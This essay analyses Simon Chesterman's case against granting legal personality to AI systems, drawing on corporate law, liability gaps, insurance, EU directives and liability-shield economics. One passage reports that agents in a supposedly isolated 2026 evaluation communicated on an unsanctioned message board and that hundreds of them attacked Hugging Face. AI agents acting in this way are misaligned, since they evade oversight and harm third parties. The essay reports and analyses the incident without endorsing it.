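# Simon Chesterman on legal personality for AI and its limits

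## Legal personality and the comparison with corporations

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues that most legal systems could treat artificial intelligence (AI) systems as persons, since they already treat companies and other non-human things that way. But he thinks the reasons offered so far do not show that legal systems should do so.

Legal personality, or legal personhood, is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Nearly every legal system recognises two kinds of person. Natural persons are human beings, whom the law recognises because they are human. Juridical persons are non-human entities to which the law gives certain rights and duties. The business corporation is the usual example, but religious and governmental bodies can also be juridical persons. In *Rights for Robots*, a 2022 blog post, Chesterman explains that lawmakers created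 limited liability corporations to encourage entrepreneurship, and that when someone sues one for wrongdoing, the corporation is liable and its investors are not.

A state may grant legal personality for instrumental reasons, because the grant is useful to others, or for inherent reasons, because the entity ought to have it given what it is. Corporations got their status for instrumental reasons and human beings for inherent ones. Chesterman complains that writers on AI blend the two. They begin with usefulness (someone to blame when a machine does harm, someone to own what a machine creates) and then illustrate the case with robots so human-like that they seem to deserve the status. This is a problem because the two kinds of reason require different evidence. If the aim is to compensate injured people, an insurance scheme might work as well as a new legal person, and nobody has to settle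 whether the machine is conscious. But no insurance scheme could satisfy the claim of a being that deserved to be a person.

Chesterman came to the subject from international law. According to his NUS Law profile, *Simon Chesterman*, he now also leads work on governance and policy at the university's AI institute. He makes his argument most fully in a journal article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020). He restated it in *Personality* (2021), the fifth chapter of his book *We, the Robots?*, and in *I, Robot?* (2024), a handbook chapter on humanoid machines. He took it up again in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a draft chapter for a book about law and superintelligence, meaning machines that surpass humans in nearly every intellectual field.

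### The events of 2017

Three events in 2017 gave the speculative question of legal personality for AI some practical importance, and the most serious came from the European Union. Members of the European Parliament passed a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study how the law should compensate people harmed by robots. The vote was 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. Members worried that a machine that learns and decides for itself could cause damage that nobody can trace to a particular human's mistake. Paragraph 59 lists six possible remedies. Five involve compulsory insurance, compensation funds, a public register and limits on liability for those who pay in. The sixth is "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which the most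 sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" and would have to make good the damage they cause.

The request was tentative. Members wanted the Commission to explore the options, and three paragraphs earlier they had written that, at least for the present, a human and not a robot must bear responsibility. Parliament later backed away even from this request. In its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted a month after Chesterman's article came out, it said that AI systems did not need legal personality because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

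The other two events had much less legal substance. In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, a moderator interrupted an on-stage interview with Sophia, a humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, to announce that Saudi Arabia had made it a citizen. A ministry confirmed the award but, according to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017), did not reply when the German broadcaster asked what benefits came with it. A week or so later Shibuya Ward, a district of central Tokyo, issued a special residence certificate to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. The ward wanted to make local government more familiar to residents, according to the news report *AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (2017). In *AI in Japan*, Microsoft, which developed the chatbot with the ward, describes a ceremony with the mayor but mentions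 no resulting right or duty.

In 2020 Chesterman called both awards gimmicks and set the European resolution apart from them. That seems right, because a status without any stated rights or duties is hardly a legal status. The 2026 chapter is less clear, since Chesterman writes of "publicity stunts" directly after describing all three events. If he means to include the resolution, he understates its importance, because it was a formal, if cautious, request to the body that drafts EU law.

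### Why corporations are persons

People who want legal personality for AI systems usually point to the corporation. Chesterman therefore examines the rival explanations of why corporations are legal persons and asks what each would mean for an AI system.

On the aggregate theory, which some call contractarian, a corporation is a convenient way for a group of people to deal with outsiders. The members could negotiate separate contracts that limit their liability and settle who owes what, but the corporate form lets them do this together at lower cost. "The company" is shorthand for a set of arrangements among human beings. Chesterman finds this theory the least applicable to AI systems, which have no members whose dealings they could represent.

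The fiction and concession theories have separate origins, but Chesterman treats them as one for practical purposes. Under both, corporations have personality because a legal system chooses to give it to them. In the 1819 *Dartmouth College* case, the US Supreme Court described the corporation as an artificial being that exists "only in contemplation of law". The state grants personality for a purpose, such as encouraging people to start businesses or letting an institution outlive its founders. That purpose was easier to see when a charter or special statute created each company, before incorporation became a formality during the twentieth century. This account does not require the new person to be human or to contain humans, so it could easily extend to AI systems.

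Realists disagree with both accounts. They hold that a corporation exists as a social fact before the law recognizes it and that it acts independently of its members. The most extreme version holds that it is also a moral person. Of the three theories, realism offers the most to advocates of AI personality because it treats recognition as something an entity can deserve. If a company's independent conduct gives it a claim to recognition, a sufficiently independent machine might have one too.

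Chesterman thinks the fiction and concession accounts best fit what legislatures and courts do. He observes that realism appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to legislators and judges, and that even an entity that existed before the law would still need the state to recognise it. On the accounts he prefers, personality is whatever the state chooses to grant, so the state could grant it to an AI system. Whether it should is a policy question that these accounts don't answer, and this limitation shapes his whole argument.

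### Dewey, rivers and temples

Chesterman ends his survey of the theories by quoting the American philosopher John Dewey's line that "person" signifies what law makes it signify. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, Dewey (1926) objected to the search for an inner property, such as a will, that anything must have to be a legal person. He proposed using the word for any "right-and-duty-bearing unit", a phrase he took from the legal historian F. W. Maitland, and setting aside its everyday and philosophical meanings. He compared this to calling a wine "dry", which doesn't imply that it has the properties of dry solids. Dewey added that courts had long managed without agreeing on what a legal subject is, and that theories about it had sometimes hindered them.

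Dewey's article puts more limits on what the law can sensibly treat as a legal subject than the famous line suggests. He wanted to define a legal subject by its effects, and asked whether a thing has different social consequences when it bears rights and duties. Human beings and corporations pass this test, but trees and molecules fail because they would behave the same way whatever rights anyone ascribed to them.

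Legislators have since granted legal personality more freely than Dewey would have. Chesterman lists temples in India, the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which a 2017 statute made a legal person, and the ecosystem of Ecuador, whose 2008 constitution gives rights to nature. He also cites a 1991 English decision that recognised the personality of an Indian temple, and takes it as a sign that if one state made AI systems persons, others would probably recognise them. The 2017 statute changed the conduct of the people around the river, not the river's flow, since New Zealand appointed trustees to act for the natural features it had made persons. If those effects count as the river's own, the river passes Dewey's test, but so would almost anything with a good enough trustee.

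An AI system falls somewhere between the tree and the company, depending on how it works. In discussing punishment, Chesterman says that the threat of a fine would influence an AI system only if its programming led it to maximise economic gain. A legal duty would change how such a system behaves, so Dewey would have had to count it as a candidate for legal personality. Other systems, like the tree, would behave the same with or without the duty.

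Chesterman says that an entity either is a legal person or is not, but that one legal person may hold far fewer rights and duties than another. Ecuador's ecosystem, for example, has rights but no obligations. Corporations can own property, borrow, make contracts and commit crimes, but even in the United States, where their constitutional protection is arguably strongest, they have no right against self-incrimination. Similarly, in international law, states have full personality and international organisations have varying degrees of it.

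Nobody can judge a proposal for AI personality until its author says which rights and duties it would include. Chesterman considers the two simplest combinations. Rights without duties would defeat the purpose of most proposals, which is to make someone answerable for harm. Duties without rights seem better, but an AI system that cannot own property could not pay damages. A central fund could pay on its behalf, but that would amount to compulsory insurance.

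The same observation weakens one of Chesterman's own objections. In the 2021 chapter he calls AI personality "too simple" because it puts a wide range of technologies into a single, ill-suited legal category. That is a fair criticism of the phrase "electronic persons", but it has less force against a legislature that uses the spectrum to write one limited status for delivery robots and another for trading software, much as company law already offers several forms. Chesterman replies in the 2020 article that if a particular case did call for a separate person, existing legal forms could supply one, for instance by incorporating each autonomous vehicle.

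### Made of humans, made by humans

The comparison with corporations looks strong if the law can create persons at will and decide what their personality entails. Chesterman's main answer is that a corporation consists of human beings and operates through them, whereas an AI system is something they make. He makes this point in one sentence of the 2020 article, citing S. M. Solaiman's 2017 study of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees.

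The difference matters most for duties. When a court fines a company, its managers feel the fine or fear the next one, and Chesterman notes that corporate penalties are aimed at the humans who might otherwise use the company for their own gain. An AI system has no such people inside it. In 2026 Chesterman adds that people can trace a corporation's decisions to its agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators. This second contrast is more a matter of degree, since he earlier described proving that a large company had a guilty mind as "difficult, but not insurmountable".

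Corporations are groups of humans and AI systems are not, but this distinction does not show that only groups of humans may be legal persons, because some rivers and temples already are. Chesterman does not claim that it does. In 2020 he wrote that instrumental reasons could justify personality for AI systems, and that the corporation's famous lack of a soul was no barrier in principle to treating AI systems the same way.

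The Whanganui River is a weaker precedent for AI personality than it seems. New Zealand made the river a legal person to protect it, and Chesterman describes such grants as fictions meant "to safeguard rather than empower". Most proposals for AI personality instead aim to give people who are harmed a legal person to sue. A corporation, which has managers and assets, is a closer precedent for an entity that must pay damages and respond to penalties.

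Still, rivers and temples show that the humans who act for a legal person need not be part of it, since the law can appoint them from outside. A legislature could give an AI system dependent personality, which its holder can exercise only through another legal person, and name the human or company that must act for it and answer for its failures. This would reduce the difference between being "made of" humans and being "made by" them. Corporate law may also be reducing that difference. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under US law a person could set up a limited liability company, add an AI system as a member and then resign, leaving a company with no humans in it. Chesterman calls this reading "somewhat tortured" but accepts that it suggests how legal personality might adapt.

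The distinction weakens the comparison but does not defeat it. Advocates cannot justify legal personality for machines just by pointing to corporations, because machines lack the features that make corporate duties work. Someone would have to design substitutes, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what a new legal person would add to the liability rules that already bind makers, owners and users.

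### From "insufficient" to "refrain"

Chesterman's conclusion has hardened. In 2020 he wrote that the arguments for AI personality were "insufficient to show" that states should grant it. In a 2024 chapter he similarly found that neither instrumental nor inherent reasons were "sufficient to justify legal personality for robots today". In 2026 he wrote that most legal systems could confer personality on AI, that none must, and that all "presently *should* refrain from doing so".

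The claim in the 2020 sentence is that advocates bear the burden of proof and have not met it, which is compatible with thinking that a limited experiment somewhere would do no great harm. The 2026 sentence is an instruction to every state, so supporting it requires evidence that granting personality would make things worse, not just the failure of the advocates' argument.

The shift in Chesterman's position can be overstated. The 2020 article already recommended relying on existing categories for the foreseeable future, with responsibility on users, owners or manufacturers. In the 2026 chapter, he still allows that states could create corporate structures for AI systems if they needed to, provided that any limit on liability is transparent, and his use of "presently" leaves room for machines that might one day be conscious. But his view of the corporate comparison has also changed, from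 calling corporate personality merely "different" from AI personality in 2020 to saying by 2026 that the analogy "fails in crucial respects".

Chesterman also lists options that go well beyond refraining from granting AI systems legal personality. One is for states to legislate that only natural persons and their collective institutions may hold it. He does not endorse this option over the others. Read literally, it would strip the Whanganui River of its legal personality as well as bar AI systems from acquiring it.

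He takes the firmer line because he thinks personality would "obscure rather than resolve" the questions of who is accountable and what has moral status. On accountability, he worries that developers would build autonomy into their systems and then disclaim control over what the systems do.

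## Whether AI leaves gaps in liability that a limited personality would fill

The most practical argument for making AI systems legal persons is that people harmed by them may otherwise have nobody to sue. After an accident, a court normally looks for someone who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. AI systems can make that person hard to find. A trading program may do its damage before anyone can step in. A system that learns from experience may do something that neither its developer nor its user intended or expected, and afterwards nobody may be able to explain why. Often different firms supply the model, the training data and the finished product, and each can blame the others.

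An accountability gap exists when a court can hold no existing legal person responsible for a harm. Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that the main ways of dealing with accidents are all inadequate for AI-based robots: negligence, which requires a failure to take reasonable care; strict liability, which does not; and compulsory no-fault insurance. Advocates of personality would fill the gap by making the machine a defendant. The machine that did the damage is often easier to identify than the human who was at fault, so if it were a legal person with some money of its own, the victim could sue it.

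Chesterman sees some merit in this argument. He wrote in 2026 that when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian and nobody can easily attribute the death to a human decision, "the familiar architecture of accountability begins to buckle".

### How large the gaps are

In his 2020 article on personality, Chesterman addressed the gaps in one short sentence, calling them "often overstated" and citing two of his other articles in a footnote. The strength of his reply therefore depends on those two articles.

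Chesterman's *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019, published in a journal in 2020) opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to make the car drive less erratically. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had probably been watching a singing competition on a screen. Although the car had been driving itself, there was still a company to pay compensation and a human to prosecute. Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

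Chesterman argues that negligence, product liability and insurance will deal with most of the harm that autonomous vehicles cause. As the human does less of the driving, the driver's duty of care shrinks and the manufacturer's responsibility grows. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability for accidents in autonomous mode. Chesterman calls this somewhat disingenuous, because product liability already held manufacturers to a high standard in many places. In Britain, a 2018 Act extended compulsory motor insurance to self-driving cars, so that the insurer pays the victim even when the fault lies in the vehicle. A hacker who causes a crash raises much the same legal problem as a stranger who cuts a car's brake cables.

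Chesterman also says that when people call an AI system autonomous, they usually mean that it makes decisions without further input from a human. It follows that some human chose to hand those decisions over, and the law can start with that person.

This is persuasive for cars, but cars are a favourable case because they have registered owners and identifiable manufacturers, and Britain has required drivers to carry third-party insurance since 1930. A software agent that someone downloads and runs on a rented server may have none of these. Chesterman extends his conclusion to most private-law questions about algorithms, but discusses them in much less detail than vehicles. He also concedes that criminal law needs to change, because most traffic offences assume a human driver and could punish a blameless passenger.

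*Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020), his article on opacity, only partly supports the reply. Chesterman separates three reasons why people may be unable to understand a system. If a company keeps the system's workings secret, a court can order disclosure. If the system is merely complicated, experts can explain it. But some machine-learning systems are "naturally opaque", and for these he thinks society may need new forms of explanation, or may have to accept that nobody can explain some decisions, or keep machines from making them. His main example is a Wisconsin judge who relied on a secret risk score when sentencing a man to six years in prison. The concern there is whether the decision is legitimate, whereas a pedestrian with a broken leg wants compensation and doesn't need an explanation if an insurer or manufacturer has to pay regardless.

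Opacity remains a serious obstacle where the victim must prove fault. In American law, for instance, someone who claims that a design was defective must generally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which is hard to do with a system that even its makers cannot explain. Chesterman calls such difficulties surmountable, but legal personality would not help to overcome them. A victim who sued the AI system itself would still have to prove that it had done something wrong, and would lack the same evidence. A legislature could avoid this problem by making the system strictly liable, but it could just as easily make the manufacturer strictly liable.

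### Rights without duties, duties without property

A limited personality might still be useful if it did something existing law could not. The simplest version, which grants only rights, mainly solves a problem of standing, the rule that only someone with a sufficient stake in a dispute may sue over it. Chesterman notes that making an ecosystem a person lets people sue on its behalf without showing that they have suffered harm themselves. People injured by AI systems already have standing because they have suffered harm themselves.

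Giving AI systems only duties looks more promising, and Tennessee has tried something like this. A 2017 amendment to its code defines "person" to include an automated driving system while the system is engaged, and allows the system to count as the driver. The definition applies only to the code's motor vehicle provisions, and when Chesterman wrote about it, nobody appeared to have used it to establish civil liability or impose a criminal penalty. The amendment also gives the system no money to pay with, and if a central fund paid instead, the system's personality would be a formality.

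Chesterman allows in a footnote that a system without property could still be subject to an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, and might even work off its debts. Duties-only personality would therefore have some effect. But a court can already order the company that runs the system to switch it off, and any income from the system's work would belong to somebody who could pay the debt directly.

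### The powers of a corporation

The remaining option is to give AI systems roughly the powers that corporations have. Chesterman considers each power and finds that none requires a new kind of legal person.

For Chesterman, the main attraction of giving AI systems legal personality is that they could be sued, but this helps only if there is a real gap in liability and the system has assets. He also warns that legal personality would shift responsibility away from the people and companies who bear it now.

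Chesterman finds contracts an easier case, because computer programs already make them in large numbers. High-frequency traders use algorithms that deal with other algorithms, and American legislation such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes these agreements valid without treating the programs as persons. Difficulties arise when something goes wrong, as in the Singapore case of *B2C2 v Quoine*. A software defect at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange caused seven trades, worth about $12 million, at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2, which had profited from them, sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the contracts were void or voidable because of its mistake.

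Under that doctrine, the outcome depended on whether the other side knew, or should have known, about the mistake. But programs on both sides had made the trades, and the judge held in 2019 that they could not know anything because they were deterministic and did only what their programmers had told them to do. He therefore asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the software. The programmer could not have known of an error that Quoine would make later, so B2C2 won. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on the contracts in 2020, with one judge dissenting.

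The case shows that a court can settle a dispute between two machines by looking at the humans behind them, but not that looking at the programmer will always work. The trial judge limited his reasoning to the programs before him and left open what should happen if a computer could one day be said to have "a mind of its own". Many current AI agents are not deterministic in the relevant sense, and no programmer wrote the rule by which they decide what to offer. In 2026 Chesterman wrote that the law already treats an algorithm that errs as an extension of its user, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. Unlike a pen, an AI agent can negotiate, so the comparison describes it poorly. Treating the agent as an extension of its user is still a sensible enough way to decide who should bear the risk, because the user chose to deal through the agent and expects to keep the profits.

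AI systems would need to own property and take on debt if they were to pay damages or perform contracts, but Chesterman sees these abilities as consequences of personality, not reasons for it. He says the same of tax. Bill Gates, among others, has suggested taxing robots, or the companies that own them, to replace revenue lost when machines displace workers. Governments could pursue the same end by taxing those companies' profits more heavily or requiring them to distribute shares more widely.

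An AI system also does not need to be a legal person to help run a company. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. The appointment had no effect under Hong Kong law, and the managing partner later conceded that the firm merely treated Vital as a board member with observer status. Human directors may be able to delegate some of their work to software, but under most company laws they remain ultimately responsible for managing the firm.

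### Punishing an AI system

If a legislature gave AI systems the same status as corporations, Chesterman sees little reason to doubt that prosecutors could charge them with crimes. Prosecutors would have to prove a guilty act and a guilty mind, as they do with corporations. A court could then fine the system, seize its property, suspend its licence or, in an extreme case, order its destruction. Whether punishing an AI system would be worthwhile depends on what punishment is meant to achieve.

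Chesterman concedes most on retribution, the idea that wrongs should have consequences. He accepts that fining an electronic person may be better than letting a crime go unpunished. But this is a reason to punish the machine only when no human or company deserves the punishment more.

Incapacitation means preventing an offender from doing further harm. Governments already do this to dangerous things without putting them on trial, such as by having a vicious dog put down, recalling a faulty product or revoking an operator's licence. Swiss police did something similar with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent up to $100 a week in Bitcoin on random purchases from hidden online markets. After the program bought a bag of ecstasy pills, the police seized the whole exhibition. The prosecutor brought no charges and disposed of the drugs.

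Deterrence would work only on a system programmed to avoid fines, and a developer who can program that can also program the system to avoid the crime. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has compared rehabilitation to machine learning, since both change future behaviour by correcting past errors, but developers can retrain a system without a conviction. Chesterman adds that the state's coercive powers should not be necessary either. This is too optimistic, because a developer may not want to spend money on retraining. His article on autonomy describes a better answer from Australia's transport regulators, who suggested improvement notices and enforceable undertakings for self-driving vehicles. These are coercive, but they apply to the company that can fix the software.

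A similar approach can fix traffic offences that assume a human driver. Law reformers in Australia and Britain proposed that a legal entity, normally a company, should be responsible for how an automated vehicle drives. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts a version of this proposal and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

### Dependent personality and the Roman *peculium*

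Some advocates have proposed a legal status for AI systems between that of a tool and that of a corporation. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), distinguish independent legal persons from dependent ones, which act through someone else as a young child acts through a guardian. An AI system with dependent status could own a fund and owe compensation, while a human or company made its decisions in court. In his 2020 article, Chesterman cites the book on contracts and on the possibility of incorporating individual machines, but he doesn't use the term "dependent" personality.

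Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo, whom Chesterman discusses at more length, draw on Roman law. A Roman slave was not a legal person but could trade with a *peculium*, a fund set aside by the master. The master still owned the fund, and people who dealt with the slave could generally recover from the master up to its value. Pagallo calls this a sort of "proto-limited liability company". If a trading program had such a fund, its counterparties would know how much money backed its promises, and the limit would protect its owner from ruin if the program traded badly.

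Chesterman objects that long-discarded laws on slavery may not be the best foundation for a proposal. That is a fair criticism of the proposal's appeal, but it doesn't address whether the mechanism would work. His stronger point is that legal systems can already create such structures without a new category of person. The *peculium* did not require the slave to be a person, and it benefited the master by limiting what he had to pay. An injured pedestrian, who never agreed to deal with the machine, would not benefit from such a limit.

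Dependent personality has a related difficulty. If the guardian must pay whatever the AI system cannot, the victim already has a defendant and the system's personality adds little. Otherwise, the victim's compensation depends on the size of the system's fund. A legislature could require a large fund or good insurance, but it could impose the same requirement on the system's owner.

### Users, owners and manufacturers

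Chesterman would keep responsibility with the people and companies who use, own or make AI systems. Insurance would spread the cost, and recalls and licences would deal with dangerous products. In 2026 he added that the law should ensure that code is traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against possible harm. In *We, the Robots?*, Chesterman (2021) describes insurance as less studied than the new liability doctrines lawyers have proposed, but more important because it compensates victims and shapes how companies behave. He also wants to stop people from escaping responsibility by outsourcing a task, whether to a contractor or to a machine.

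European law now answers much of the complaint about AI's opacity and about harm involving many developers. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts may order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, leaving the businesses to settle their shares.

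The directive does not close every gap. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, and this defence may cover some of the unforeseeable behaviour that worries advocates of personality. A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law by giving them access to evidence and a presumption about causation. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

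So the alternative that Chesterman recommends is incomplete even in Europe. But the missing rules concern proof and which losses count, and legislators can add them without creating a new legal person. For example, Soyer and Tettenborn, in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, propose strict liability when AI causes injury or death, and a special fault-based regime for harm to dignity or reputation. Strict liability also weakens the objection that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. A company selling a system that learns can foresee that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and can price that risk or insure against it.

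### Agents with no identifiable owner

The problem is harder when there is no obvious company to hold liable. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues discuss this case in a paper on autonomous AI agents, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). They argue that victims may be unable to trace an agent to its principal, the person it acts for, because the principal is hidden or doesn't exist. They compare AI agents to dogs and wolves, and draw on medieval English laws that treated canines differently according to how dangerous and domesticated they were.

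For agents that have a principal, the paper proposes a "digital collar" that identifies the principal and describes what the agent can do. This is close to the traceability Chesterman wants and creates no new legal person. For agents with no identifiable principal, the paper proposes a form of incorporation. An agent would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network, and the paper suggests that "wild" agents might choose to incorporate to gain access.

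The paper presents the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a warning, but the attacking agents belonged to an identifiable company, OpenAI, which was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Courts often decide questions about a company's conduct, such as whether its safeguards were adequate. Making the agents legal persons would have added about 700 defendants with no money. It would also have raised a problem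 that Chesterman noticed in 2020, how to decide what the person is when a system is distributed. The person could be each running copy, the underlying model or the whole group.

A hidden principal also poses a familiar problem, like that of drivers who flee after an accident. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by untraced drivers. An industry fund could do the same for people harmed by untraceable AI agents. Investigators could also look for whoever released the agent or pays for its computing power, and a legislature could place duties on the companies that host it.

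The best case for a limited personality is an agent that truly has no principal. Suppose that its creator has died and it pays for its own servers with cryptocurrency that it earns online. There may be nobody left whom it would be fair to hold responsible, and a fund would make other people pay while the agent's earnings went untouched. Incorporation could give victims a defendant with assets and a clear claim on them. It would work only for agents that would register to get network access and could not get it in other ways. The most dangerous agents might evade the restrictions, and their victims would still need a fund. Chesterman's position allows for a limited personality in this case, since in 2026 he accepted that states could create corporate structures for AI systems if such structures turned out to be needed.

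## How AI personality could shield makers and users from liability

Most AI systems still have a maker, an owner or a user with money, and making the system a legal person could protect those people from claims they face now. Chesterman raised this objection in a few sentences in 2020 and gives it much more weight in his 2026 chapter.

### How the claim moves

Chesterman calls damages from a machine that owns nothing "an empty formality". If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, existing law usually lets the pedestrian claim from the manufacturer, the owner or an insurer. If a statute made the car a legal person responsible for its own driving, the manufacturer could answer the claim by arguing that the car was liable instead. The car would own little apart from itself, and after the crash it might be scrap. The pedestrian would collect whatever there was and bear the rest of the loss.

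Chesterman draws on the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warned in 2017 that people would use robots as liability shields, meaning arrangements that keep claims away from those who control or profit from an activity. They expected companies to build robots for the work that carries the most legal risk. Chesterman wrote in 2020 that legal personality for AI would give people an incentive to transfer risk to the AI systems that received it.

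Giving an AI system legal personality would not by itself shield its maker or users from liability. A delivery driver is a legal person, but someone the driver runs over can still sue the driver's employer. A legislature could likewise make a self-driving car liable alongside its manufacturer, and a pedestrian it hit would be no worse off. The manufacturer would be shielded if a statute, or a court interpreting one, let the car's liability replace the manufacturer's. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution did not settle whether a machine's liability would replace its maker's.

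### What the shield does to safety

A shield also changes how much care people take. In an invented example, a vehicle has assets of 50,000 and a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000,000 in harm. A precaution costing 2,000 a year would halve that chance.

| Who pays for the harm | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving | Worth 2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully liable maker | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
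| Vehicle alone, with assets of 50,000 | 500 | 250 | 250 | No |
| Vehicle with full insurance priced to risk | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Vehicle with its assets and insurance for 300,000 | 3,500 | 1,750 | 1,750 | No |

A fully liable maker buys the precaution because it costs 2,000 and saves 5,000 in expected damages. If only the vehicle is liable, it can never lose more than 50,000, so the precaution saves just 250 and nobody buys it, though it would still prevent 5,000 in expected harm. The vehicle's potential victims are then left with an expected uncompensated loss of 9,500 a year. Economists call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". The problem doesn't depend on bad faith, because an honest owner who compares costs would also skip the precaution.

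Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive if the insurer charges 10,000 without the precaution and 5,000 with it. The insurer must be able to check whether the owner has taken the precaution, since a flat premium would not reward safety. That may be difficult for software with a short accident record. The policy must also cover enough of the harm. In this example, the vehicle's assets and insurance must total at least 400,000 before the precaution pays for itself, so a policy for 300,000 is too small.

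Once such a policy exists, personality adds very little, since the owner or the manufacturer could buy the same cover at the same price.

### Why investors get a shield

Company law similarly protects investors, who can ordinarily lose only what they put in, because this encourages entrepreneurship. Few people would buy a small stake in a business they could not supervise if they might lose their home over one accident.

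This reasoning has always been stronger for some creditors than for others. A bank that lends to a limited company can charge more interest or ask for a personal guarantee, but a pedestrian injured by the company can do neither. The reasoning is weaker still for AI systems. In 2026 Chesterman pointed out that the shield would protect engineers and developers in place of shareholders. A typical small shareholder has no say in how a product works, whereas the developer designs it. If the developer is a company, its investors already have limited liability, so AI personality would add a second layer that protects the company's own assets from liability for its product.

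Chesterman describes two safeguards that usually accompany limited liability. First, a company must disclose its status in its name, with a label such as "Ltd" or "LLC". This helps people who choose to deal with the company, but not people hurt in a road accident it causes. Second, courts can pierce the veil, though they do so sparingly. This means setting aside a company's separate personality to reach the people or companies behind it.

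Chesterman accepts that lawmakers could develop veil piercing for AI systems, but suggests that if a human can manipulate an AI system to escape liability, the system may not deserve separate personality. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI system earns personality through independence. It is less effective against a proposal to grant personality purely because it is useful. A parent company can control its subsidiary completely, and the law still treats the subsidiary as a separate person because this is useful.

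Bryson and her co-authors raise the opposite problem. An advanced robot may have nobody directing it after its creation, so a court that pierces the veil would find no one behind it. They also warn that courts may not know how to treat a new kind of legal person, citing the International Tin Council, which governments used to manage the price of tin. The Council ran out of money in 1985, and its creditors sued the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the members were not liable for its debts. The judges had no precedent for looking behind a legal person of that kind.

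### The subsidiary objection

Companies can already provide much of this shield without AI personality. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (New York, 1966), a taxi ran down a pedestrian. The company that owned it had two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. Its shareholder, William Carlton, allegedly ran ten such companies as a single business. The state's highest court held that splitting up a fleet this way was not enough on its own to make Carlton personally liable.

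If a taxi owner could do that with paperwork in 1966, an AI developer can do it now. Chesterman accepts transparent corporate structures for AI systems under the usual company rules, so he cannot object to every limit on liability for AI. His objection has to be that a freestanding AI person would lack things a company has, such as owners with money at stake, directors with duties and a long line of court cases on abuse of the corporate form.

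That difference is real, but it weakens the liability shield as an argument against personality. A badly funded subsidiary leaves the pedestrian in the same position as a badly funded robot, because the victim's compensation depends mostly on how much money the law requires someone to keep available.

### Many entities, one model

AI may make the subsidiary problem much worse. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, presents an economic model by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats AI personality as a grant of limited liability over a separate pool of assets, and asks when such a grant is compatible with an efficient level of care. He assumes AI entities cost almost nothing to create and that many of them run on the same underlying model.

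If entities are cheap to create, owners can split a business into many of them, each with little capital. In the earlier illustration, one company with twenty vehicles has assets of 1,000,000, enough to pay for one accident, so the precaution is worth buying. If the vehicles are split among twenty companies, each has 50,000 and none buys it. Companies with four vehicles don't buy it either, because each has only 200,000 at stake. Zucca similarly finds that entities with a few units keep most of the protection from liability, and that capital requirements set for each entity lose their effect.

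Insurance works well when accidents are independent, because the many customers who have no accident pay for the few who do, but a defect in a shared model can cause harm through thousands of entities at once. The developer is best placed to prevent this, yet Zucca says that under current liability rules it pays for only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. That share may rise in Europe under the new product liability directive, at least for injury and property damage.

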